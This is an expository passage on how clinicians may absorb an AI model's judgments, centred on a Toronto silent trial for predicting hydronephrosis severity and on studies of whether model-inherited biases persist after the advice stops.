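Outside the laboratory, one clinician seems to have learned from a model that was not supposed to advise anyone. Kwong and colleagues reported the case in the medical journal *NEJM AI* in 2024, and the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto describes it in *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*. SickKids researchers had built a model that used ultrasound images to predict the severity of hydronephrosis, a condition in which a urinary tract blockage can obstruct a child's kidney.

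The model was in a silent trial, in which researchers run a model on current patients without letting its predictions inform their care. Mandy Rickard, the nurse practitioner who led the clinic, also oversaw the model and found that she could anticipate how it would classify an ultrasound. Over three years, the share of children with hydronephrosis whom she sent for an invasive nuclear scan fell from 80% to 58%.

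Kwong and colleagues call this "induced belief revision". They say it can come from repeatedly seeing a model's inputs and outputs (model-induced) or from collecting and labelling the data (data-induced). Unlike "inherited bias", the term also covers beneficial changes, and they judged this change to be beneficial.

The case is suggestive but can't show that the model caused the change. Vicente and Matute cite it as a change in a group of clinicians, but the hospital's account describes only one clinician. Rickard was seeing up to 100 children a month and gained three more years of experience, which could also have made her more selective about scans. Working on the data could also have taught her something, even if nobody had trained a model on it. A lower scan rate is an improvement only if she did not miss more obstructions, which the rate doesn't measure.

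If the model did cause the change, the user-alone baseline from a silent trial can already contain some of the model's influence, which the trial's designers may overlook. Suppose the hospital later introduces the model and finds that 55% of children now have the scan. The model would seem to have made almost no difference compared with the 58% at the end of the silent trial, but the fall from the original 80% would be 25 points. The same process could spread a faulty model's errors before anyone had approved it for use. Rickard's team suggests limiting how much clinicians see of a model during such a trial, especially when one person provides most of the care.

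### Days and weeks later

Vicente and Matute wrote in 2023 that biased recommendations can influence people "in the long term", but their unassisted phase began as soon as the advice stopped. Sessions in the two online experiments on warnings averaged about 14 minutes. The Cornell researchers measured attitudes weeks before the writing task, which makes the shift easier to detect, but they measured only the task's short-term effects. Rickard's scan rate changed over three years, but she was seeing the model's output during that time.

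A delayed test would help to distinguish the two explanations of the tissue results. It would compare users who stopped receiving advice a minute ago with others who stopped a week or a month ago, and both with people who never received it. The never-advised group would need the same delay, because people may also forget the original instructions. People should start looking carefully again well within a day, so any bias that remained the next day would point to a learned rule. A bias that disappeared would be harder to interpret, because people also forget rules.

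Repetition probably matters as well as time. The Behavioural Insights Team found no carry-over once its chatbot was gone. However, its participants had received advice on only one scenario for each bias, whereas Vicente and Matute's participants saw the same mistake ten times. People who use a model at work may see its characteristic mistakes hundreds of times.

Whether experience corrects an inherited bias depends partly on how well people learn from outcomes. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* suggests that even professionals find this difficult. Physicians in the study saw an AI's classifications of patients alongside the results of giving or withholding a treatment, and they struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted the AI. The researchers had not told them whether anyone had validated the system, and acknowledge that many probably assumed someone had. In ordinary practice, the evidence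 is often less complete. A doctor who has learned from a model to dismiss a certain kind of scan may never hear which of the patients sent home were ill.
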